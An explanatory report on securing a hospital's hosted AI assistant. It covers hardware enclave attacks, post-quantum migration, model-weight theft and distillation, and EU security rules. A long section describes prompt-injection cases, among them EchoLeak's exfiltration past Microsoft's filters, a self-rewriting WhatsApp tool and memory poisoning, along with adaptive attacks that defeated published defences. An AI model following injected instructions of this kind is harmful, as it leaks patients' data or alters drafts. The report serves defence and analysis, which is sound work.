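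The attack equipment is cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at under €50. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the operator already has.

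TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for AI services because it defeats attestation. When Intel's software signs a report, its secret key determines which entries it looks up in a table. The researchers worked out the key by recognising the ciphertext of those entries. They could then sign false reports for machines with no protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum summary. The researchers also presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. A hospital whose software accepted such reports would send patient letters to an ordinary server while believing that the chips protected them.

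The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities (Intel, 2025) and took the same position on the later TEE.fail attack (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD planned no fixes for TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or for physical memory aliasing, the method behind Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). Nvidia said that physical controls and protections such as Intel's reduce the risk to its GPUs (Goodin, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025).

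Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. This is a fair criticism of the marketing claim that even the operator cannot read the data. But the risk depends on where the server is. Some blockchain networks accepted machines from anyone who could present a valid attestation, so an attacker could work at home on their own server. Guards at a large cloud company's data centre would probably stop an outsider from tampering with a server, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore considers machines there more resistant to physical attack.

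However, the cloud company runs the physical security for its own machines. If a hospital wants confidential computing to protect its data from an American court order, physical security run by an American company offers little reassurance. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether governments could compel a cloud company to attack its own protected machines.

Later fixes have mostly made stolen keys less useful. Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the damage from false attestations generated by the researchers' demonstration tool, but customers benefit only if their software fetches the new lists. Intel also recommends an integrity-checking mode, available on its newer server processors, as additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM. A software update cannot change the encryption method, so a full repair needs new chips.

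Some services now check that a server is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. The hospital could ask its host which platform certificates belong to the machines in Frankfurt and have the seller's software reject all others.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Three attacks published in 2026 need only software, so locks and guards don't prevent them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential machines and forge their attestations. The researchers reported that it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server chips.

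The third, TDXRay, recovers prompts from Intel's confidential machines without decrypting their memory. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of it in a table, and the host can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer accesses. By first sending its own prompts, the host can match each location to a piece of text. It can then reconstruct a doctor's question from the sequence of locations, with over 90% similarity to the original, according to *OTRO* (2026).

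Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says developers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. That makes the tokenizer's developers responsible for prevention. A seller that advertises confidential computing should be able to say whether its tokenizer follows that guidance, and which chips and firmware its host uses.

Even with these flaws, confidential computing improves on an ordinary server, where a curious administrator needs no special skill to read a prompt. It gives much less assurance against a host determined to read the data, or a government that can direct the host. For information that would interest a foreign intelligence service, running the model on the hospital's own machines is still safer.

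### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the host or the chips. The hospital would encrypt its question, the server would calculate on the ciphertext without decrypting it, and only the hospital could decrypt the result.

Homomorphic encryption can in principle keep data encrypted while a model processes it, but it is far too slow for the assistant. Each addition or multiplication on encrypted numbers takes many times more computation than on ordinary ones, and the schemes can only approximate some of the functions that language models use. In demonstrations up to 2025, a model with about 100 million parameters typically took minutes to process a short passage. The model that Asad and Grunseid tested is about 2,000 times larger and produced thousands of tokens a second on protected GPUs. Homomorphic encryption is more practical for small,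 fixed calculations, such as computing a risk score from ten laboratory values.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

Encryption on the network can also fail years after the doctor has received her answer. Her browser and the gateway usually agree on a key using RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker who records the whole connection today could recover the key later and read the question. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

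The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Services often combine an old method with a new one during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both.

An EU roadmap from June 2025 asks member states to begin the transition to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2026, and to move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many medium-risk systems as feasible by the end of 2035. It is a recommendation and creates no new duty for a hospital or its suppliers. Patient letters stay sensitive for decades, so they should be covered by the end of 2030 at the latest.

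### What the December statement means for prompts

The timetable may already be too slow. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet services rely on while testing unreleased models. These flaws are mathematical, so attackers may not need a quantum computer to exploit them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, more than three years before the EU's date for high-risk uses.

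The statement does not name any algorithm. According to Tsai, Cloudflare head Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Cloudflare decrypts requests at OpenAI's European gateway, so his advice is directly relevant to hosted AI.

Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone has stolen prompts or can enter either company's servers. A prompt in a 30-day log is normally on a disk encrypted with a symmetric method such as AES, which uses one shared secret key and does not depend on RSA or elliptic curves. The companies' remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods. This suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods and not in disk encryption. Stored prompts could still be exposed if a service used a vulnerable public-key method to protect the disk's key or to send a backup to another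 data centre.

The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reads this as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent. But an attacker who has already recorded encrypted traffic can wait for a way to decrypt it. Moving to new cryptography in 2027 will protect only later connections, and deleting a prompt from the provider's log does not delete the attacker's copy. The companies also warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so others could find the same weaknesses.

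Confidential computing may need the same migration. Goodin explains that Intel's attestation key uses an elliptic-curve signature. If the undisclosed weaknesses extended to such signatures, an attacker might forge attestations without touching a server.

The hospital should ask which of the links from the doctor's browser to the gateway, from the gateway to the model server, and from the archive to the retrieval store already use post-quantum key agreement. It should also ask how quickly its suppliers can replace an algorithm, which Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes as the real measure of readiness. The archive link is the most urgent because the first upload to the retrieval store contains every letter, while a recorded question exposes one patient. The hospital should not start that upload until the connection uses post-quantum cryptography.

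## How are model weights protected against theft?

The server that processes the hospital's letters also holds the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines. A competitor can gain much of the model's ability without copying the weights, by sending it questions and training another model on the answers. EU law requires the makers of the most capable models to protect those models against theft, but largely lets each company decide which attackers to prepare for.

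### What a thief gains

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

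Someone who steals the weights also escapes the owner's controls, because filters, abuse monitoring and account bans run on the provider's servers. The owner can't recall a stolen copy either. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The risk that stolen weights pose to the hospital depends on whether the weights are already public. If the model maker offers them for download, only the version the seller fine-tuned is worth stealing, and that version may contain patient data. If the weights are secret, a thief could also use them to prepare attacks on the hospital's assistant.

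RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. Most would be familiar to any security team, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. One of RAND's examples is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. ISO/IEC 27001 and C5 audits examine defences against many of these methods. The audits are less useful against extraction and distillation, the two methods on the list that use the model's own answers.

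### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The article does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access among the dangers to consider, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

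The model maker has the duty to protect the weights. In the hospital's case, the weights are on the cloud host's server, so the model maker has to secure them through its contract with the host, as under ETSI's baseline. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may also cover models that a company uses internally but never releases.

Until a harmonised standard exists for these models, a company can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Its security duties are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

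### Commitment 6 and its appendix

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a company must protect a model until it securely deletes the weights or publishes them for download. It first defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must account for the model's current and likely future capabilities. The Code does not mention foreign intelligence services here, so a company must decide for itself whether to count them as expected threat actors.

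The company must then take measures appropriate to that goal, including those in Appendix 4:

| Subject | Main objectives | Measures listed |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filters, regular patches |
| Stored weights | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying | A register of all devices and locations, copying alerts, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
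| Weights in use | Prevent access while the model runs | Decryption only in temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Interfaces | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights | Access checks at least every six months, code reviews, limits on output |
| Insiders | Stop theft or sabotage by staff or by models | Background checks, training, isolated environments for models |
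| Assurance | Find out whether the defences work | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, outside reviews, constant monitoring |

If an administrator at the cloud host tries to copy the weights to a private laptop, this should trigger an alert because the laptop is not in the register. The administrator could instead try to read the weights from the running server's memory. Confidential computing would make this much harder, but a company can argue that the technology isn't appropriate for its servers.

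A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the change in its Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company also states the Security Goal and explains how its defences meet it, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The Code calls for independent reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company makes the initial judgement.

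Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But protection under the Code can therefore lapse as public models improve, even though the hosted model has not changed. It is also unclear how the test applies to a model that is better than any public model at writing software but worse at chemistry. Article 55 contains no such exemption, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

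### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the other signatories may never need that chapter, because it concerns the few companies with the most advanced models.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign it. Meta is still not on the list of signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

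Providers that don't sign the Code still have the duty in Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must report their measures to the AI Office and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but would then have to prove compliance in the same way.

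At first, the AI Office promised patience with signatories that needed time to put the security measures in place, because the Code had only recently been published. That reason is much weaker now that the legal duties have applied for 16 months. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

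### RAND's five security levels

Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system can probably stop. The examples here apply these levels to the hospital's cloud host.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist tries passwords from an old leak |
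| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | A criminal sends the same fake login page to 500 companies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A resentful administrator copies the files |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An intelligence agency attacks the host as one of over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The agency assigns a team to develop tools for this host alone |

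Each security level (SL) adds measures to those of the level below it. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers and has outsiders test its security. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of security protect them. SL4 requires isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

Every Security Goal must cover roughly the same attackers as SL3, but Appendix 4 omits some of what RAND recommends at that level. It includes regular searches of data centres for unauthorised people and devices, as well as confidential computing, which RAND reserves for SL4. It lacks the two independent layers, approval by several people for sensitive access, and decoy systems that expose intruders. A company that implemented only the appendix could therefore fall short of SL3. The Code does not allow this, because a company's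 measures must meet the Security Goal and the appendix is only part of them.

RAND's levels rest largely on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. RAND presents the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

### What the laboratories disclose

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the level each laboratory had reached was not public, but estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's estimate, and the laboratories may have improved since.

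*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its security work aligns with the Code. Alignment does not show which level of security a company has reached, because two companies can both follow the Code while preparing for different attackers. A hospital choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should therefore ask each company which attackers its Security Goal covers, which RAND level an outside tester has confirmed, and whether these answers also apply to weights on another company's cloud.

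### Recovering a layer through queries

Attackers can work out some of a model's weights from its answers, even without access to the weight files. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

The attack used simple algebra. A language model's last step is to multiply a list of internal numbers, *h*, by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to produce a score for each possible next token: scores = *W* × *h*. In ada, *h* had 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Every set of scores was therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. The researchers collected somewhat more than 1,024 sets and counted the independent patterns in them to learn the length of *h*. They could then calculate *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

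The service did not display all the scores, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose, and the researchers used this setting to work out the rest. OpenAI and Google later restricted such features. The researchers still lacked the other layers, so they could not run a copy of either model. The attack is mainly a risk for services that return detailed numbers, because those that return only text reveal much less. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that nobody could be sure how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

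### Sixteen million questions to Claude

Imitation is less precise but has happened on a far larger scale. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

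| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is valuable for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

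Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. But the announcement only describes this data and includes no reply from any of the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so its account needs independent confirmation. OpenAI partly supported the account when it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security.

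The announcement also doesn't establish how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models. An imitation has its own weights and may be worse than the original at everything its makers didn't ask the original about. It may also lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, because its makers can copy the useful answers without the refusals.

European rules don't clearly cover copying a model through distillation. RAND counts distillation as a way to steal weights, but the Code refers to "model theft" and "unauthorised access" without mentioning imitation. Using fraudulent accounts to distil a model is arguably unauthorised access. If a paying customer did it more slowly with a genuine account, the dispute would mainly concern the terms of service.

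### What limits and monitoring can do

Limits on outgoing data work best against someone copying the files, because the weights are far larger than the answers a server sends. Suppose a server holds one terabyte of weights and produces 10,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, its answers need only 40 kilobytes a second. If the network allowed no more than that, copying the weights would take over nine months. An attacker who controlled 1,000 such servers could copy a different piece from each and finish in about seven hours, so the company also has to limit the total across all its servers. An intruder with full control of a server can switch off a limit set in software, which is why RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware at SL4.

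These measures don't stop an insider from stealing a disk, so providers have to rely on the register of copies, locked rooms and approval by several people to prevent that.

Limits on the number of questions are much weaker against imitation. The 16 million exchanges average roughly 690 per fraudulent account. A doctor who asks the assistant ten questions a day would pass that number in ten weeks, so a limit strict enough to stop the fraudulent accounts would also stop ordinary customers.

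Monitoring can detect activity that per-account limits miss. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment methods or timing, and for thousands of similar prompts aimed at one ability. It has also tightened identity checks for the account types that fraudsters most often exploited, such as education and start-up accounts. But by the time a pattern is clear, the imitator has already collected the answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but still counted 13 million exchanges.

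Such monitoring can also inconvenience honest customers. The hospital's assistant attaches the same system prompt to every question, so its traffic is repetitive too, and a poorly designed filter might block it. Monitoring gives providers another reason to keep prompts, although payment details and timing can help expose a network of accounts without them.

### Too weak against states, or too detailed?

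CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. One objection is that the chapter asks too little, because a company can try to justify a security goal that leaves out intelligence agencies, even though they would be interested in a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, arguing that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms the companies partly define. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them.

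However, a duty to withstand attacks by the most capable states would be very hard to meet. RAND notes that commercial models must stay online constantly, which limits how far a company can isolate them. It also notes that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. If the law required SL5 today, companies might have to withdraw their best models from hosted services, and the hospital would lose access to them.

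Others could object that the Code is too detailed, since it names particular technologies, including a network login standard called 802.1X and a type of chip for storing encryption keys. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can lead a security team to focus on a fixed list instead of its organisation's own needs. This objection is weaker, because companies may substitute equivalent measures and the Code qualifies several of its demands with "as appropriate", so the main burden is paperwork.

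The Code is specific about security tools but vague about which attackers companies must defend against. Tools change quickly, and companies understand them better than regulators do. The public has a greater interest in the choice of attackers, because a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with its maker. A better version would set a minimum RAND security level for each degree of dangerous capability and leave more of the technical choices to companies. For example, it could require SL3 for every model under Commitment 6 and SL4 once tests show that a model gives substantial help with weapons. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027.

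## How far do the standards protect against prompt injection?

An attacker can carry out prompt injection using only text that the model will read, without a stolen password or a copy of the weights. ETSI's baseline mentions the attack in its introduction but has no provision specifically for it. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines it, then covers all threats specific to generative models in one short subclause. ETSI's general rules can still prevent much of the damage, especially the rule on permissions.

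### Why database filters do not carry over

Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's input into a database command, the visitor could type part of a command and make the database reveal or delete records. Programmers now send the command first, with gaps for the visitor's input, and the database treats whatever fills a gap as a value, even if it reads like a command.

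A language model has no such gaps. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes its input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. In the hospital's case, that sequence contains the seller's system prompt, the doctor's question and passages from patient letters. The model has to interpret a letter's sentences to summarise it, which exposes it to any instructions they contain. Model makers place markers between the developer's text and the rest, and train models to give the developer's text priority. Training makes models likely to follow that priority, but nothing on the server enforces it.

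Filters cannot make up for this, because a harmful instruction needs no special characters. Family doctors' letters contain many legitimate requests, such as "please send me her latest blood results". A filter that removed every request would make the letters useless, and one that blocked particular phrases would miss the same request in other words or another language.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

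An attacker can steal data through an injected instruction only if three conditions hold at once. The assistant must be able to read private data, process text from an untrusted source, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The hospital's assistant meets all three, since it searches patient letters, some of those letters come from outside practices, and its drafts leave the hospital once a doctor signs them.

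Removing any one condition prevents the theft. The hospital can't refuse letters from other practices, but it can restrict what the assistant reads and where its drafts go. If the assistant can open only the letters of the patient in question, it can't reveal other patients' diagnoses. If software takes the recipient's address from the hospital's own directory, the attacker can't redirect the draft.

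Changing a draft is easier than stealing data. An attacker who uses a forged letter to double the dose in a draft doesn't need access to other records or a way to send data out of the hospital. The attack succeeds if a doctor signs the draft without checking it. Measures against data theft therefore don't prevent the attack that could hurt a patient most.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case of data exposure through prompt injection involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let an outsider obtain these by sending an email, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents as the data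 Copilot could reach.

The victim did not have to click on anything. Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email during normal use and follow the instructions in it. Its answer could then contain an image link with private data in its address, and the browser would have sent that data out when it automatically loaded the image. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that Microsoft already had a classifier for such emails, a filter for outgoing links and a list of domains from which the browser could load images. The attack got past all three, and it got past the list by going through a Microsoft domain that was on it.

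Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. There was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers and told customers in its advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that they did not need to do anything. One repair to a hosted service protects every customer at once, but customers have to trust the provider that the repair works unless they can run attacks of their own.

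GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record of the flaw, classifies it as a failure to neutralise "special elements", a category that also covers database injection. The label fits poorly because ordinary language has no fixed set of special elements to neutralise. It may also wrongly suggest that one repair is enough. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published a year later, records another command-injection flaw that could let an outsider obtain data from the same product.

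### Agents and their memory

An agent is a model that carries out actions, such as sending messages or filling in web forms, so an injected instruction can trigger actions as well as alter an answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The cases included an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another that poisoned an agent's memory. Constantin traces all four to the same flaw.

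A browser agent usually meets all three conditions for theft by design. It reads pages that anyone can write, it works in a browser where the user may be logged in to email or a bank, and it can submit forms. If the agent saves notes between sessions, a planted instruction can take effect days later, after the page that contained it has disappeared. The hospital's assistant keeps no notes of its own, but its retrieval store has a similar effect because a letter stays there for years.

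The security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). These figures count attempts and give little indication of how many succeeded.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, showed that this can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using methods that adapted to each one. A typical automated attack proposed several texts, scored how well each worked, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also held a competition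 in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

| Type of defence | How it works | Injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted request so that the model concentrates on it | Over 95% against both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign; every case tested against StruQ |
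| Detection | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% against three detectors; 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know | 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Attacks from the fixed lists succeeded far less often, as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Microsoft also uses Spotlighting as one of its layers of defence, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

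Detectors failed partly because many successful injections looked harmless. One described a routine company policy that required the agent to delete a file. A detector strict enough to block it would also block genuine office messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

The study probably overstates the danger from a single forged letter. Its attackers had large computing budgets and, in the tests on detectors, could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt. Someone who posts letters to a hospital gets no such feedback. But if the seller offers the same assistant to any clinic, a criminal could open an account, test letters on invented patients and send the hospital only one that worked.

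### Results for the models of 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than the systems in that study. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, but its tests differ between models.

| Model and month | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
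| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, each attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | None |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, those for Opus 4.8. A single figure for a model means little, because results depend on the number of attempts and on the task, as the February difference between coding and screen use shows. If each attempt on the screen-driven system had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attackers would have succeeded within 20 tries. The actual figure was 78.6% after 200, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A customer needs to know which kind of scenario its own product resembles.

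The Decoder reported the July result under the hopeful title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, even without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested, so resistance to instructions hidden in a document does not imply resistance to a malicious user.

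These results don't show that prompt injection is solved. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios, and attackers will look for different ones. OpenAI said in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. Its GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed directly into the chat well, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The referral letter is an attack through outside content. More training is not guaranteed to help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times.

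The hospital also can't assume that published results apply to its assistant. Anthropic achieved its best figures in its own software, with its own safeguards protecting some of the models. The seller runs a fine-tuned model on another company's servers, and the fine-tuning may have weakened the resistance to prompt injection the model maker trained into it.

### Permissions, confirmation and separated plans

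Restricted permissions work even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, because the database enforces them. But they also limit legitimate use. A doctor who wants to compare ten patients with the same rare disease would need a different tool, or a wider permission for that task.

Asking the user to confirm each action gives less protection than it seems to. SmarterArticles describes how the security company Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a harmless-looking tool could take over an agent connected to WhatsApp. After installation, the tool changed its own description to text that led the agent to send the user's message history to an attacker's number. The agent sent it through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. A doctor's signature on every draft is better protection because the doctor approves particular words rather than a tool in general,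 although a doctor who signs 40 drafts a day will eventually miss something.

The most thorough defences separate the plan from the untrusted data. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. In the hospital it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees only the doctor's request. It writes a short program: find this patient's letters, extract the changes in medication, draft a reply, address it to the patient's family doctor.
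2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When a step requires reading a letter, the software passes the text to another model that has no tools. That model can only return an answer, such as a date and a dose.
4. The software labels every piece of data with its source and with who may receive it, and checks these labels before any action.

The hidden line in the referral letter reaches only the model without tools. It can corrupt that model's answer, but it cannot add a search for other patients to the program, which the planning model has already written. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Microsoft's related design, FIDES, also controls how information flows through an agent.

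Such designs have drawbacks beyond the lost tasks. Someone has to write the rules on who may receive which data. Some requests are also hard to plan in advance. If a doctor tells the assistant to "do what this letter asks", the letter's author determines the plan. The design also doesn't guarantee that the extracted information is true. If the forged letter gives a false dose, the reading model will extract it and the software will deliver it to the right family doctor. Even so, separation suits the hospital's assistant well, because replies to family doctors follow a few predictable patterns.

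### What ETSI's baseline covers

ETSI's provisions don't mention prompt injection, but several apply to it. The most directly relevant one requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines these as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, and prompt injection fits that definition.

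| ETSI's rule | Status | Effect on the malicious letter |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Binding | Covers the letter, but sets no test or success rate |
| Check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model | Binding | Supports screening of letters; less clear once the service is running |
| Grant only the permissions that the system needs | Binding | Keeps other patients' letters out of reach |
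| Back up human oversight with technical measures where it serves as a risk control | Binding | Requires more than a doctor's signature |
| Check that outputs give users and operators no unintended influence | Recommended | Does not mention outsiders such as the letter's author |
| Include AI-specific attacks in threat models | Recommended | Names poisoning and two privacy attacks, but not injection |

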